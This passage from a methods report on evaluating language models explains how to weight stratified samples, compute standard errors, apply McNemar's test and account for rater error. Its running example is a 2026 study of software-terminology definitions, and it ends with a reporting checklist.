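Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) used such a sample in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping words. For example, they dropped "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter. They prompted six model configurations, all now several releases old, to classify each definition as correct or incorrect and explain why.

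The researchers could check all the verdicts automatically, but had to read the explanations themselves. For each model, they labelled the reasoning in 100 responses to correct definitions (50 with the right verdict and 50 with the wrong one) and 100 responses to false definitions, split the same way. That made 1,200 judgements.

For the correct definitions, Ejaz and colleagues publish the first three columns of figures below. The last two columns, and the margins of error and combined scores that follow, are this report's calculations.

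| Model | Right verdicts | Sound explanations among right verdicts | Sound explanations among wrong verdicts | Joint score | All sound explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 80% | 12% | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 98% | 2% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 100% | 62% | 33.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 84% | 2% | 27.6% | 29.0% |
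| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 80% | 8% | 17.8% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 84% | 14% | 13.7% | 25.4% |

The joint score is the share of verdicts that are right multiplied by the share of right verdicts that have sound explanations. For Opus 4.6, that is 0.746 × 0.80 = 59.7%. Adding the sound explanations of wrong verdicts, 0.254 × 0.12 = 3.0%, gives the overall share of sound explanations, 62.7%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the overall share is 0.332 × 1.00 + 0.668 × 0.62 = 74.6%.

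Without this weighting, the samples would greatly exaggerate the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Opus 4.6 had 46 sound explanations in its sample of 100 and GPT-5.2 had 81, a gap of 35 points. Weighting reduces the gap to 12 points because Opus 4.6 gave the right verdict much more often overall than in its half-and-half sample.

Opus 4.6 therefore leads on verdicts and on the joint score, while GPT-5.2 with reasoning leads on sound explanations. To find out whether these gaps could be due to the choice of sample, the evaluator needs a standard error. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the general formula. For two groups that are much larger than their samples, it is approximately

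standard error = √(w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where w is each group's share of all responses, p the share of sound explanations in its sample and n the size of that sample. This gives 4.4 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.6 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. The standard error of the gap is √(4.4² + 4.6²) = 6.3 points, which makes the 95% margin about 12.

GPT-5.2's lead on sound explanations is about 12 points, plus or minus 12, which is just within sampling error. Opus 4.6's lead on the joint score is about 26 points, plus or minus 8, so it is much less likely to be due to sampling error. Both margins are slightly too small because the formula treats a perfect sample as having no uncertainty. All 50 of GPT-5.2's right verdicts in the sample had sound explanations, but the true rate could be as low as about 93%.

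The same number of labels would have given a more precise estimate if the samples had matched each model's mix of right and wrong verdicts. With about 75 right and 25 wrong verdicts for Opus 4.6, and 33 and 67 for GPT-5.2, the margin of error on the gap would have been about 11 points. Choi and colleagues found a larger effect when they estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark from 200 labelled answers, grouped by the model's confidence. The typical error was 4.6 points with equal samples from each group and 2.5 points with samples proportional to group size. Equal samples are still reasonable if the evaluator mainly wants to study a rare group, such as sound explanations of wrong answers.

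#### What the labels and the questions leave out

GPT-5.2's lead on explanations also depends on the rubric. When a model wrongly rejected a correct definition, Ejaz and colleagues labelled its reasoning correct if its criticism was accurate but its standard was too strict. A stricter rubric could count this reasoning as wrong because it leads to rejecting an authoritative definition. Under that rule, GPT-5.2's share of sound explanations would fall from 74.6% to 33.2%.

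Correct definitions are half of the test, and a model that accepted everything would get all of them right. Opus 4.6 rejected 63.0% of the false definitions, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejected 96.1%. When both halves count equally, Opus 4.6 still has slightly more right verdicts, about 69% against 65% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 now has the higher joint score, about 65% against 58% for Opus 4.6, because all its right verdicts in the samples had sound explanations.

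The sampling margin on that 7-point lead is about 5 points, not counting the uncertainty in GPT-5.2's two perfect samples. The lead seems fairly good evidence that GPT-5.2 was more often right for the right reasons across the whole test, although Opus 4.6 was far ahead on the correct definitions.

The weights should reflect every category the researchers used to draw the sample. The samples of false definitions contained equal numbers with a missing phrase and with swapped words, but about 81% of the false definitions that Opus 4.6 accepted had a missing phrase. The published table combines the two kinds, so readers can't use it to estimate correctly how often, across the full set, Opus 4.6 noticed a fault and accepted the definition anyway. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) handles a similar problem by weighting each sampled case by the number of cases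 of its kind in the full set divided by the number sampled.

Missing responses can also change a score. For false definitions, the published counts for GPT-5 Nano add up to 4,355 instead of 4,618, and the reported 89.6% is a percentage of the smaller number. If the 263 missing responses counted as failures, the score would be 84.5%.

Ejaz and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out human bias in the labels, but they don't report how well raters agreed. Each of GPT-5.2's sampled wrong verdicts on correct definitions counts for about 1.3 percentage points of its score. If another rater had rejected nine of the 31 explanations labelled sound in that group, GPT-5.2's lead on explanations would have disappeared.

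### Comparing labels on the same responses

The two labels in a cross-table belong to the same responses, so an evaluator shouldn't compare their rates as if they came from separate samples. *McNemar's test* uses only the responses on which the two labels differ. In the invented table, counting "partially correct" as not correct, 34 responses have only a correct answer and 4 have only a correct explanation. If answers and explanations were equally likely to be correct, these 38 responses should split about evenly. The test measures how far they depart from that:

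z = (34 − 4) / √(34 + 4) = 4.9

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 81% and 51%. But a stricter rubric for explanations would widen the difference, so the test doesn't show that the model is worse at explaining than at answering.

McNemar's test is more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. In another invented example, model P has a joint score of 47% on 100 questions and model Q has 55%. The strength of the evidence depends on how often only one of them got both parts right:

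| | Only P | Only Q | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that often succeed on different questions | 10 | 18 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| Models that mostly succeed on the same questions | 1 | 9 | 2.5 | 0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good. The scores are the same in both rows, but only the second gives good evidence that Q is better. Readers can't work out the split from the two percentages, or even from each model's cross-table, so evaluators should publish the labels for each question. For the same reason, the software terminology study's published tables don't allow a paired comparison of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

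The p-values in the table come from the *mid-p* version of the test, which is recommended in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013). The traditional exact test adds up the probabilities of the observed split and all more uneven ones. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, so it gives smaller p-values. In one medical example with 161 patients, 22 of whom changed status, the exact test gave p = 0.053 and the mid-p version gave 0.035. The mid-p version kept the rate of false alarms below 5% in all 9,595 situations that Fagerland and colleagues examined.

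### Adding rater error to sampling error

Raters marked 51% of the hypothetical model's explanations correct, with the usual 95% margin of error of about 10 points. That margin covers only chance variation in which questions were on the test. The raters also add error, since a different third rater could have moved the score to anywhere between 40% and 58%.

More questions would reduce the sampling error but not the bias from a lenient rater. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows this problem with model judges. In tests involving safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored choices such as the judge and the wording of the prompt were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for them. As the number of items grew, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often, because they narrowed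 around an estimate that still depended on those choices. The same should apply when one person settles every dispute.

Errors that mostly go in one direction also shift the score itself. Suppose raters accept 95% of sound explanations and 20% of faulty ones. If they accept 51% of all explanations, the true share of sound ones is

(0.51 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 41%

Choi and colleagues use this correction for model judges that check answers, but the same arithmetic works for human raters if a more reliable expert can supply the true labels. If the two acceptance rates are estimated from 50 sound and 50 faulty explanations, the corrected score for 100 responses is 41%, plus or minus 16 points. With 10,000 responses the margin would still be about 9 points, and reducing it much further would require more expert labels.

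Correcting a judge can therefore take more human work than it saves. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on a multiple-choice benchmark, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Only six pairs would have needed fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to estimate accuracy directly from a random sample. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as direct estimation. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored nearly as well. The correction depends on the difference between how often a judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

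An evaluator without expert labels can't make this correction, but can show how much the score depends on the raters by adding one line that gives each rater's score next to the final one. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of text that models write before their answers, reports a rate for each of its five human annotators as well as the mean.

### A reporting checklist

A published evaluation should include the following, so that readers can calculate the score they need and judge how far to trust it:

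1. **The full cross-table for each model.** Give counts as well as percentages, and list refusals and unusable responses separately. If the raters labelled only a sample, explain how it was drawn and give the size of each group in the full set. Publish the labels for each question if possible.
2. **The rubric.** Include the rules for "partially correct" and for sound explanations that conflict with the final answer, along with the formula for any combined score. The researchers behind *e-ViL* could not compare earlier models because previous studies had asked annotators different questions and calculated the final scores differently.
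3. **The number and expertise of the raters.** State how many people labelled each response and what they could see. In *Thinking Inertia*, for example, the annotators did not see the model's name, its final answer or whether that answer was correct.
4. **Agreement for each label before adjudication.** Publish the table of the raters' first labels for answers and another for explanations. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) reports that its automatic scoring first agreed with a human annotator on 86.4% of 125 answers. After corrections to both the scoring and the annotator's labels, agreement was 99.2%, which the study rightly calls a consistency check and not an independent validation.
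5. **The rule for disputes.** Say who settled them, whether that person saw the earlier labels, and what happened when three raters chose three different labels.
6. **How many labels the rule changed.** Give the number of disputes for each part, how they were settled, and each rater's own score before adjudication.

For the invented exercise, a short note under the cross-table could cover most of the last four points:

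Two subject teachers labelled all 100 responses independently, without knowing which model wrote them. They agreed on 92 final answers (kappa 0.75) and 71 explanations (kappa 0.54). A third teacher labelled the disputed parts without seeing the earlier labels, and matched one of the first two teachers each time. The first two had labelled 50 and 48 explanations correct, and the final count was 51.
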